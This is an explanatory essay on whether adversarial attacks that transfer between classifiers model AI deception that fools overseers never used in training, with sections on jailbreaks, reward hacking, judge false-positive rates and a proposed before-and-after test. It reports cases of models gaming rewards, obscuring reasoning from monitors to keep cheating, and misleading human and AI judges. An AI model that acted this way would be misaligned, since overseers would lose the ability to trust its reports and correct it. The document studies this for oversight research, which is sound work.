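# Transferable adversarial attacks as a model of deception that works on new overseers

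## Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and AI overseers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In the usual example, an attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a program that used to label the photograph "pig" now labels it "airliner". Researchers showed in 2004 that spam filters had this weakness, and from 2013 they found it in neural networks that recognise images. They also found that an image made to fool one model often fools others.

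AI systems now check a lot of the work that other AI systems do, and developers train systems to produce more of what the checker approves. A system trained this way may learn to produce flawed work that the checker accepts. The same work might also get past a different checker that wasn't used in the training. Images altered to fool one image classifier can also fool others, so they are a possible model for this problem, though how good a model depends on the details of both cases.

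### Classifiers, features and gradients

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's guide to the field, defines classification as predicting which of a set of categories an input belongs to. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels becomes 120,000 numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier combines these with its own internal numbers, called parameters, to calculate a likelihood for each category. For a photograph of an aeroplane, it might return 99.9% "airplane" and 0.1% "cat". The category with the highest likelihood becomes the label.

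Training runs labelled pictures through the classifier and adjusts its parameters to lower a quantity called the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low likelihood.

A feature is a pattern in the input that a model relies on when it decides. Nobody specifies which features a classifier should use. Whiskers might be a feature for "cat", but so might a faint texture that no person would notice, as long as it accompanied the label "cat" in the training pictures. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts a case in which researchers trained models to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The models picked up on signs of which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. These signs helped predict pneumonia in the training data but weren't signs of the disease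 itself, and the models did much worse on unfamiliar scans. A pattern that two models both rely on is a shared feature, and shared features are a common explanation of why one altered image can fool both.

The gradient makes an attack efficient. It is a list with one entry for each number in the picture, giving how fast the loss would change if that number went up slightly. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes starting from a picture of an airplane, finding the direction of change that makes "cat" more likely, and pushing the picture slightly that way. Someone with full access to the classifier can compute the whole list at once, using the same procedure as training, instead of testing pixels one at a time. Someone who gets back only the word "airplane" has no direction to follow, because a tiny change to the picture leaves that word the same.

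### What the attacker maximizes

The standard formula for an adversarial example is short:

maximize L(f(x + d), y) over all changes d no larger than e

*Lecture 11* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), notes from a course at MIT, illustrates it with the pig photograph that was classified as an airliner. The photograph is x, a list of numbers, and its correct label, "pig", is y. The change d is a list of the amounts to add to each number, so x + d is the altered photograph. The classifier is f, and f(x + d) is the set of likelihoods it returns for the altered photograph. L is the loss, which goes up as the likelihood of "pig" goes down. The limit e is the most that any number in the photograph may change in either direction.

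The budget is a proxy for the requirement that the picture still shows a pig. Without a budget, the attacker could replace the picture with a photograph of an airliner, and "airliner" would be the correct label.

Training and attacking are nearly the same calculation. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss on fixed pictures, while an attack changes a picture to raise the loss with the parameters fixed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) puts the attack inside training as a defence, choosing the parameters that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the most damaging changes allowed by the budget.

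*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses linear models to show how changes too small to see can matter so much. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are 100,000 inputs, the weights average 0.01 in size, and the attacker moves every input by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the total. Each move contributes almost nothing, but together they shift the total by 0.007 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 7. If the model converts its total into a likelihood by the usual logistic formula, a shift of 7 can raise a category's likelihood from 3% to 97%. Random changes of the same size, as in a noisy picture, mostly cancel out and would typically shift the total by about 0.02.

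Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave enough like linear models for the same thing to happen. With a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave to a picture of a panda. In a test on handwritten digits, they used a much larger budget, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits easily. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews several rival explanations and leaves open whether linearity is the main cause.

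The formula above describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label instead. An untargeted attack on a photograph of a Siberian husky may only change the label to Alaskan malamute, a mistake many people would make. A targeted attack that gets a dog labeled as an airplane is stronger evidence that something is wrong with the classifier.

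### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. *Jailbroken* (2023) describes such an attack using two prompts. The model would refuse the original prompt, so the attacker submits a modified one, hoping to get an on-topic answer to the original. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, adds a test for success. A judging function takes the original request and the model's reply, and returns "true" if the reply fulfills the request. The function doesn't receive the modified prompt, because the rewording may have changed the text too much for a meaningful comparison.

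Under Vassilev and colleagues' glossary, any modified input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior" is an adversarial example, a definition broad enough to include jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are still worth distinguishing, because they need not cause a factual error. A classifier that labels a pig an airliner is wrong about the image, whereas a jailbroken language model's reply can be entirely accurate. The failure is that the model complied where its developer had trained it to refuse, and another developer may set different limits. So when a single prompt works on two language models, it doesn't follow that both misinterpreted it. They may have interpreted the request correctly and share a weakness in how they learned to refuse.

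Jailbreaks also differ mathematically from adversarial images. They have no counterpart to the budget e, since the attacker can rewrite the whole prompt. And because text is made of separate units, an attacker can't simply follow a gradient in small steps, the way they can when adjusting pixel brightness by 0.007.

### Source models and target models

An attacker often has no access to the parameters of the model under attack. *Jailbroken* assumes exactly this: its attackers have a chat window and nothing more. One way around the obstacle is to work out the attack on a different model and then try the finished result on the one that matters. The model on which the attacker optimizes is the source model. The model on which the attacker tries the finished attack is the target model. Transfer is the success of an attack on a target model that played no part in making it. (A "targeted" attack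 is something else. It aims at a chosen error, and it may or may not involve a second model.)

The words "played no part" are stricter than common usage. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways of getting a source model. Some researchers query the target model and train a substitute on its answers. Others train a group of models without querying the target. Researchers call both transfer, but in the first case the attack uses information about the target, so its success is less surprising. Only the second case resembles a system facing a checker it has never been trained against.

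### Overseers, judges and what training rewards

An overseer is a person or AI system that evaluates another system's behaviour and can approve or reject it. People have done much of this work, but Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* notes that the human judgments used in training vary and contain errors. These judgments are also slow to collect, and AI systems produce far more text than people can read. Rogero says AI often monitors models' written reasoning, or helps to monitor it, because of this volume. A language model that oversees by scoring or accepting outputs is called a judge.

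In June 2026 Cursor, a company that makes coding software, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming test. By the reviewing model's count, Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts. That figure depends on how accurately the model judged them.

The basic measure of how easily bad work gets past an overseer is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong or bad outputs that it accepts. If a judge accepts 30 of 100 wrong answers, its false-positive rate is 30%, however it treats right answers. The share of its acceptances that are mistakes is a different quantity. If the judge also accepted 90 of 100 right answers, that share would be 30 out of 120, or 25%. A judge that can only accept or reject has just one way to be wrong about a bad answer, so for such a judge there is no difference between targeted and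 untargeted attacks.

Judges can be used to train a system as well as to filter its finished work. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs and receives a score for each, called the reward. Training then adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The system learns a policy, which is the rule by which it produces all its outputs. If a judge provides the scores, the policy shifts towards whatever the judge accepts, whether or not the judge is right to accept it.

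A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a policy faces questions it can't answer correctly. Of every 100 wrong answers, 90 are plain and 10 happen to be persuasively written. The judge accepts 10% of the plain answers and 60% of the persuasive ones. After each round, training changes the policy so that its new answers have the same mix of styles as the ones the judge just accepted.

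| Round | Persuasive answers per 100 | Wrong answers accepted per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 |
| 4 | 96 | 58 |

Real training moves in smaller steps, and a policy that can find correct answers can learn to give those instead of wrong answers that the judge accepts. But two points from the table hold more generally. The false-positive rate nearly quadrupled although the judge never changed, so the rate depends on the answers as well as the judge. The calculation also doesn't require the policy to aim to mislead anyone.

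Something similar happened by accident at OpenAI. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company built a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training, to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained on it mentioned them more. OpenAI used some of those outputs to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning these creatures more often.

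Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is given, without doing the intended task. It doesn't always involve fooling an overseer. In one early example, a simulated boat that was meant to finish a race went round in circles collecting bonus points. In another, people judged whether a simulated claw had grasped a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the ball and the observer so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. This second kind is relevant to deception because the reward depended on an overseer's false belief.

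Whoever judged the claw was its training overseer, because their approval shaped its behaviour. A new overseer is one whose approval played no part in shaping the behaviour, such as a second observer standing to one side, who would presumably have noticed the gap. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of cheating is a new overseer for that model as long as its verdicts don't affect the reward. If developers build those verdicts into the reward, the monitor becomes a training overseer. Rogero reports, citing work by researchers at OpenAI, that models trained this way can learn to obscure their reasoning and keep cheating.

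Every overseer makes some mistakes, so the transfer of deception to a new overseer should be measured by how much training increases that overseer's errors. Suppose a new judge accepts 20 of 100 wrong answers from a policy before training, and 20 of 100 after the policy has learned to satisfy a different judge. The training has not added to the new judge's errors. If the new judge instead accepts 45 after training, on questions of the same kind, only the 25 extra acceptances could be attributed to transfer.

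## The argument from transferable attacks to deception of new overseers

Suppose training against one judge makes a second judge accept more wrong answers. Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition, and philosophers and biologists tend to use different ones.

### Deception by intention and by function

*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. In one example, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. The traditional definition doesn't count this as deception, because she didn't mean to cause the false belief. Some philosophers think she has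 deceived him, while many others would say she only misled him.

This definition is hard to apply to an AI system. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, Heather Roff argues that intending to deceive requires a theory of mind, which includes the ability to reason about what others want and intend, but that AI agents can learn deceptive behaviour without one. Some researchers look for intentions in the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. In a survey also called *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) say it is uncertain whether such reasoning amounts to a real intention.

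Biologists needed a definition that worked without intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. This looks like deception, though a firefly surely has no plans for the male's beliefs. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, describe the usual solution, which is to call a signal deceptive if it carries misinformation and systematically benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measured the misinformation in bits. A signal m carries

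log2( P(q | m) / P(q) )

bits of information about a state of the world q, where P(q) is the probability of q and P(q | m) is its probability given the signal. The signal misinforms if it raises the probability of something false or lowers the probability of something true. To make up some numbers, suppose a male firefly would find a mate at 20% of the places he might visit, and at 80% of those that show the right flash. A *Photuris* flash then raises the probability of a mate from 20% to 80% at a place that has none, so it carries log2(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits of misinformation.

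Artiga and Paternotte reject the requirement that deception benefit the deceiver, partly because people sometimes tell lies that help the listener at the liar's expense. They propose that a trait is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it does misinform. They define a trait's function as the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. This definition also separates deception from error. If a capuchin monkey gives an alarm call because it wrongly believes a predator is near, it misinforms the others but doesn't deceive them, since alarm calls exist because they have been accurate often enough.

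A workable definition for overseers combines these ideas by calling a behaviour deceptive by function if it persists because it causes false beliefs that benefit the deceiver. In training, the reward is both the benefit and the reason the behaviour persists, so the dispute about benefits hardly matters. A judge's acceptance of a wrong answer can stand in for a false belief, whatever goes on inside the judge. Chen and colleagues use a similar definition and allow the receiver to be an evaluation system. However, they compare the receiver's belief with the sender's belief rather than with the facts, which brings back some of the difficulty that a functional definition is supposed to avoid. Their way of telling deception from fabrication is more useful. They look for false signals that become more likely the more they benefit the sender, recur in similar situations, and measurably change what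 the receiver does.

The argument from adversarial examples requires only the functional definition of deception, because an altered photograph can fool a second classifier without having any intentions. A developer who relies on a second judge has much the same problem whether or not the policy intends to fool it, since the judge accepts wrong answers either way.

The functional definition leaves some cases unclear. A policy may earn reward for a confident tone on right answers and then use the same tone on wrong ones, which is closer to the monkey's mistake than to the firefly's flash. If the policy answers 90% of questions correctly, most of the reward for sounding confident probably comes from correct answers. If it answers only 20% correctly, most of that reward may well come from wrong answers that the judge accepted, and calling the tone deceptive is then fairer.

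### Three grades of target-general deception

Target-general deception is deception that works on overseers that played no part in shaping it. It has three grades, which differ in what must transfer to the new overseer.

The simplest case is a reused output. Suppose a wrong proof gets past judge A, and someone then submits the same text to judge B. This is like an attacker trying the same altered photograph on a second classifier.

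A fixed habit is a more general case. For example, the policy may have learned to follow every doubtful step with a claim that it checked the step carefully. It does this on new questions too, so B receives text that A never saw. The habit has to work on both judges, even though no single proof has to fool them both.

The most flexible grade is a strategy that the system adjusts to each new overseer. The system might write tidy explanations for an overseer that reads its code and concentrate on passing the visible tests for one that runs it. Artiga and Paternotte mention an animal case that looks similar. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with a rival, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around.

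Adversarial examples are a poor model for adjusted strategies, because a system that adjusts to B may exploit a weakness that only B has, without relying on shared features. B counts as a new overseer only if the system adjusts using information other than B's verdicts, such as a description of B. If the system tries an answer on B, gets a rejection and tries something else, B's verdicts have helped to shape the deception.

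Biologists have ranked deception in a comparable way. *Evolution and Function of Deception* distinguishes misleading body form, fixed patterns of action, learned behaviour and tactical deliberation. *Detecting Animal Deception* (2015) describes another scheme, by Robert Mitchell, in which each of four levels includes the characteristics of the one before. The grades of target-general deception don't have to build on one another, since a system could adjust well to both A and B without ever producing one answer that fools both.

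### The four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Inputs optimized to fool one model often fool other models.
2. They do so because the models share features.
3. Overseers share features in the same way.
4. Deception shaped by an overseer's approval is relevantly like an input optimized against a model.

So deception shaped by one overseer will often work on new overseers.

Premise 1 is an observation, and premise 2 proposes an explanation for it. The argument depends mostly on premise 2. The fact that altered photographs fool several image classifiers is, by itself, little reason to expect that a flawed proof which fools one judge will fool others. But if shared features cause transfer, it should happen wherever models share the right kind of feature. Other explanations of transfer are possible, though.

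Premise 3 needs a narrow reading, in which the shared features are patterns that both judges treat as signs of a right answer and that wrong answers can also have, such as a confident tone or a neat layout. Two judges that both check the arithmetic also share a feature, but it won't help an answer with an arithmetical mistake get past either of them. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, make a related point about animals: a copy only has to look like the original to a particular observer, given what that observer can perceive. An observer with different senses may notice the difference at once.

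Premise 4 depends heavily on the word "relevantly". An attacker's search and a policy's training both favour whatever gets the desired verdict from one particular model. But the search produces a single input, while training produces a rule for answering many questions.

The "often" in the conclusion is vague. One clear case is enough to show that deception can work on a new overseer. To show that it usually will, a researcher needs it to succeed in most cases across a fair sample of overseers and tasks. The claim that it reliably will is much stronger, because it means that the deception hardly ever fails, even against an overseer that the developer chose for being different from the first.

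If B accepts 60% of a policy's wrong answers, each one usually gets through, but the chance that ten in a row do is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, assuming that B's verdicts are independent. If B accepts 95%, the chance is about 60%. A developer who investigated every rejection would probably catch the first policy quickly and could easily miss the second. Still, if a policy can deceive a new judge at all, that judge's approval doesn't prove an answer right.

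### Matching the two cases

The philosopher Mary Hesse laid out analogies in two columns, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains. The rows show how the two cases resemble each other, and each column shows how the parts of one case depend on each other. The table below adds a third column for the main differences.

| Adversarial example | Deception of an overseer | Main difference |
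|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Training process | Training can produce deception without anyone aiming for it |
| Source model | Training overseer, A | A may give only verdicts, with no gradient to follow |
| Target model | New overseer, B | B may be a person |
| Change to one picture | Change to the policy's parameters | The policy goes on producing new outputs |
| Higher loss | Higher reward | Right answers earn reward too |
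| Limit on the change, so that the picture still shows a pig | Answer key, to confirm that the answer is still wrong | The key puts no limit on how much the answer changes |
| Wrong label | Acceptance of a wrong answer | A classifier has many wrong labels to choose from |
| Features that both classifiers rely on | Apparent signs of quality that both overseers rely on | Overseers may have ways to check the work itself |

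Jailbreaks fit this table badly, because a jailbroken model needn't be wrong about anything. It complies, and compliance isn't a false belief.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for this inside three open language models. They averaged a model's internal activity over harmful requests, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and called the result the harmfulness direction. They also found a separate direction for refusal. They then asked the model whether harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, could cause harm. The model tended to answer yes when they pushed its activity along the harmfulness direction, but no when they pushed it along the refusal direction, so making the model more inclined to refuse hadn't made it classify the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports similar internal structure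 in five model families.

Zhao and his co-authors also found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without fully reversing the model's judgement that the request is harmful. Similarly, an overseer might recognise an answer as wrong and approve it anyway, which would be a serious failure of oversight but not deception. Jailbreaks that make the model judge a harmful request harmless are closer to deception. A jailbreak that transfers to another model is therefore weaker evidence for the argument than an altered image that transfers.

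### What makes an argument by analogy strong

Counting matching rows is a poor way to judge an analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but that gives us no reason to think congruent line segments are too.

Hesse set three requirements for analogies in science: the two cases must have observable similarities, the parts of the better-known case must be causally related, and nothing essential to that case may be known to be missing from the other. For example, physicists once modelled heat flow on fluid flow, but a fluid is conserved and heat turned out not to be, so in Hesse's view the analogy was no longer acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that these requirements are too strict,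 because mathematicians argue well from analogies that involve no causes, and which differences are essential depends on what the analogy is for.

Paul Bartha's account deals with this by starting from the explanation. His first condition, prior association, requires a clear connection in the better-known case between the features the two cases share and the further feature someone wants to infer. His second condition, potential for generalization, requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the other case, with no critical difference preventing it.

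In the argument about overseers, premise 2 supplies the connection by linking shared features to transfer. Premises 3 and 4 concern whether that connection could also hold for judges and trained policies. Bartha's conditions help to sort the differences in the table. The difference between pixels and words doesn't matter in itself. Learning from verdicts alone would be a critical difference if attacks transferred only when the attacker had followed the source model's gradient. The missing limit on changes would be critical if only changes too small to see transferred.

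The argument would still have some use if premise 2 were false. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory. Pointed objects attracted the laboratory kind, so he suggested that they might attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one, and he finished with "Let the experiment be made." An analogy like his makes a conclusion worth investigating without establishing how probable it is. Similarly, the argument from adversarial examples gives researchers a good reason to look for target-general deception, but they have to measure how often such deception works.

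### A before-and-after test

A fair test starts with a policy and a set of questions whose answer key neither overseer sees. B judges the policy's answers, and the researcher records B's false-positive rate. The researcher then trains the policy on A's approval alone and freezes its parameters. The frozen policy answers the same questions, and B judges again with the same instructions. B must not influence the training, even indirectly, as it would if the researcher trained five policies and kept the one B rated highest.

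Suppose B accepts 40% of the wrong answers before training and 60% afterwards. Only the increase of 20 percentage points is evidence of transfer.

Even those 20 points might have another cause. For example, half of the original wrong answers might be to easy questions, where B accepts 20% of wrong answers, and half to hard questions, where B accepts 60%, so that B accepts 40% overall. If training teaches the policy to get every easy question right and changes nothing else, the only wrong answers left are to hard questions. B's false-positive rate then rises to 60%, although no wrong answer has become more convincing.

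Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, dealt with this problem by calculating the false-positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Their overseers were people who had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. With one of the reward models, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, which is close to the invented case. The overseers were only partly new, because the reward model had learned to imitate other people's judgements.

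Another possibility is that any further training makes answers more convincing, whoever approves them. A control can check for this. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained one policy on a judge's approval of its answers to school maths problems and a second, the control, on whether its answers were correct. Training on approval raised the judge's acceptance rate by 14 points with no gain in accuracy. In the control, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy moved by less than one point. If a control in the invented case had raised B's false-positive rate from 40% to 45%, only 15 of the 20 points could be attributed to A's approval.

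Zhou also trained a policy to satisfy three judges at once, then tested its answers on a fourth judge that wasn't used in the reward. The fourth judge's false-positive rate rose from 56% to 85%. The 29-point rise is evidence of transfer, but the fourth judge came from the same model family as the policy and one of the training judges. The result therefore doesn't show how a less closely related overseer would have judged the answers.

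The test has to measure acceptance of wrong answers, because persuasion isn't always deceptive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to debate an opponent with "consultants" trained to argue unopposed. The debaters' strategies transferred better to convincing a judge that wasn't involved in training. But this doesn't measure how much deception transferred, because a model that convinces a new judge of a true answer hasn't deceived it.

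Small changes to the test can separate the three grades. To test for reused outputs, the researcher shows B wrong answers that A has accepted, some from before training and some from after, and compares B's verdicts. To test for a fixed habit, the researcher has the frozen policy answer new questions. The frozen policy may still adjust its strategy, because the rule it learned may depend on what it knows about its overseer. To check for this, the researcher can run the test once without telling the policy anything about B and once with a description of B. If B accepts 60% of wrong answers in the first run and 75% in the second, the 15-point increase suggests that the policy is adjusting to B.

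## Why an image that fools one classifier can fool another

The argument's first two premises are that attacks often transfer and that shared features are the reason. Both come from work on image classifiers. Researchers have demonstrated transfer many times since 2013, but the rates range from under 1% to nearly 100%, so an explanation has to account for the failures as well as the successes.

### How researchers found transfer

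In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. To test whether such a finely tuned change depends on accidents of one network's training, they split 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in half. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half, and a third, the same size as the first network, on the second half. Then they altered a set of test pictures until the first network got every one wrong, and showed the same pictures to the other two. The table gives the share each of them misclassified.

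| Change to the test pictures | Different size, same training pictures | Same size, different training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the first network | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Enlarged change in the same direction | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise as large as the enlarged change | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Both networks already got about 2% of the unaltered pictures wrong, so an error rate of 5.9% was a modest increase. The enlarged changes transferred far better, while noise of the same size did almost nothing, which shows that the direction of the change mattered.

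Goodfellow and colleagues followed an image along the direction of an attack and found that the wrong labels held over long unbroken stretches. Szegedy and his co-authors had suggested that adversarial images might lie in tiny pockets scattered everywhere among ordinary images, but two networks with separately scattered pockets would seldom have one in the same place. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that models often agree on the wrong label. When a neural network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier that those data would produce. The rate of agreement was only 54.3% for a less linear classifier, which fits the proposal, though they acknowledged that it didn't explain every shared mistake.

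Transfer also occurs between quite different kinds of classifier. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five kinds, including a neural network and a decision tree, to recognize handwritten digits. A decision tree sorts an input by a chain of yes-or-no tests and has no gradient for an attack to follow. The tree misclassified 87.42% of the images made to fool a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier. The neural network was much harder to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the model the attack was made against. One of the attacks made much smaller changes to the images than the others, which may account for some of the lowest figures.

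Papernot and his co-authors also got classifiers run by Amazon and Google to misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered images. But this isn't transfer in the strict sense, because they had trained their source model on each system's answers to 800 queries.

Making a particular wrong label transfer is harder than making any wrong label transfer. In 2016 Liu and colleagues tested large models on a large collection of images. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), untargeted attacks transferred easily, but targeted attacks rarely produced the chosen label on the target model. Targeted attacks succeeded more often when the group optimized a single change against several source models at once. The difficulty of targeted transfer doesn't protect a judge that can only accept or reject, because the only wrong verdict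 on a bad answer is to accept it.

### Two linear classifiers

A small example shows how the direction of a change can carry over. Suppose two classifiers each receive two numbers, x1 and x2, and calculate a score:

A's score = 2·x1

B's score = 1.2·x1 + 1.6·x2

A positive score means "pig" and a negative score means "airliner". Classifier A's weights form the arrow (2, 0), and classifier B's form the arrow (1.2, 1.6). Both arrows have length 2, since 1.2² + 1.6² = 4. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, where 1 would mean they point the same way and 0 would mean they are at right angles.

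The attacker may make a change of length 0.5. This budget limits the length of the whole change, whereas the budget e limited each number separately. The best change against A lowers x1 by 0.5 and leaves x2 alone. It lowers A's score by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and B's by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Whether this fools B depends on B's margin, how far its score was above zero before the attack. If the margin was 0.5, B is fooled. If it was 0.8, B still answers "pig", although an attacker who knew B's weights could have lowered its score by 1.0 and fooled it.

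In this example, the attack on A also works on B because both classifiers use x1. The attack doesn't change x2, which only B uses. A larger change to x1 can make up for this imperfect match. Lowering x1 by 0.7 lowers B's score by 0.84, enough to overcome a margin of 0.8. This is one possible explanation for why Szegedy's enlarged changes transferred so much better.

Even a weak similarity between two classifiers' weights helps an attack transfer when the input has many numbers. In a photograph made of 120,000 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.003 with any given direction. If the two classifiers' weights had a cosine of only 0.1, an attack on one would move the other's score about 35 times as far as random noise of the same length.

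The same arithmetic shows how attacking several source models helps. Suppose many linear classifiers have weights of length 2. They all put the same weight on one shared feature, and each also has a private feature that no other classifier uses. If any two of them have a cosine of 0.6, an attack optimized against n of them lowers the score of a new one by

1.2 / √(2.4 + 1.6/n)

This gives 0.60 for one source model, 0.67 for two and 0.73 for five, so five are enough to overcome a margin of 0.7. The figure rises because an attacker with more source models wastes less of the change on private features. But it never exceeds about 0.77, because the attacker can't target the new classifier's own private feature, so no number of source models will overcome a margin of 0.8.

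### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extended this kind of calculation to models that aren't linear, by treating the loss as linear close to the image. The gradient then takes the place of the weights. When an attacker follows the source model's gradient, the target model's loss rises by roughly

length of the change × length of the target's gradient × cosine of the angle between the two gradients

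A target with a large gradient is easier to fool, because its loss responds strongly to small changes in the input. If the cosine between the source's and target's gradients is close to 1, an attack on the source is nearly the best possible attack on the target. Demontis and her co-authors also found that the smoothness of the source model's loss matters. If the loss is jagged, the attacker's search can end at a point where the source's loss is high only by accident, so simpler models tend to make better sources. Their experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces agreed with this analysis.

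Alignment alone can't explain why transfer is often stronger in one direction, because the cosine is the same whichever model is the source. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained one network on adversarial images to make it more resistant to them. Images made to fool an ordinary network gave the resistant one an error rate of 19.6%, while images made to fool the resistant network gave the ordinary one an error rate of 40.9%. The difference is probably largely due to how vulnerable each target was to begin with.

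The assumption of linearity is also doubtful. Many neural networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the linear explanation were strictly right, an image and its altered copy would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions and that the network is less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. An attacker can still use the gradient to choose a direction, but it predicts less reliably how much the loss will change.

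Gradient alignment also leaves something unexplained, since it doesn't say why two separately trained networks should have similar gradients.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the similarity to the training data. They treated a feature as a function f that gives each image x a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

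average of y·f(x) > 0

which means that it tends to point towards the right label. A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the most damaging change that the budget allows to each image. If it doesn't, the feature is non-robust.

Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.5 for the shape of an animal's ears and also for a faint texture in its fur. If an attacker can lower the average for ear shape by only 0.2, it stays positive at 0.3, so ear shape is a robust feature. But if the attacker can lower the average for texture by 0.9, it falls to −0.4, and the texture points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two features.

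To find out whether non-robust features carry information, Ilyas and his co-authors built a training set whose labels all looked wrong. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they picked a category, altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier would put it in that category, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

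With randomly chosen categories, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing. It had therefore learned something true about cats from the altered pictures, even though a person would not have recognised a cat in any of them.

A second version of the experiment addressed the possibility that the alterations had added visible traces of a cat. Every picture in a category received the same wrong label, so all the dogs, for example, were labelled "cat". A network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would then label ordinary dogs as cats, so relying on visible features could only lower its score. The network trained on these pictures still classified 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. On a set of larger photographs, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the second.

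Ilyas and his co-authors also built a set of pictures containing mainly the features that an attack-resistant classifier used. A network given ordinary training on these pictures resisted attacks fairly well, which suggested that vulnerability comes partly from the data. Later tests with a stronger attack found only limited resistance, so this result now looks weaker.

If useful but fragile patterns are part of the data, separately trained networks will tend to pick up the same ones, and an attack that fools one network by manipulating those patterns should also fool another. Ilyas and his co-authors tested this by training five network designs on pictures altered to fool the network ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

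This is some of the most direct evidence for premise 2, but it is a correlation across only five designs. A design that resembles ResNet-50 in some other way might both learn more from its altered pictures and be more easily fooled by its attacks.

### Bugs and shortcuts

In a 2019 article in the online journal *Distill*, Preetum Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples are just bugs. He made altered images designed not to transfer, and found that a network trained on them couldn't classify ordinary images well. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features, but they counted his result as support for their explanation of transfer, because the images that didn't transfer also lacked useful features.

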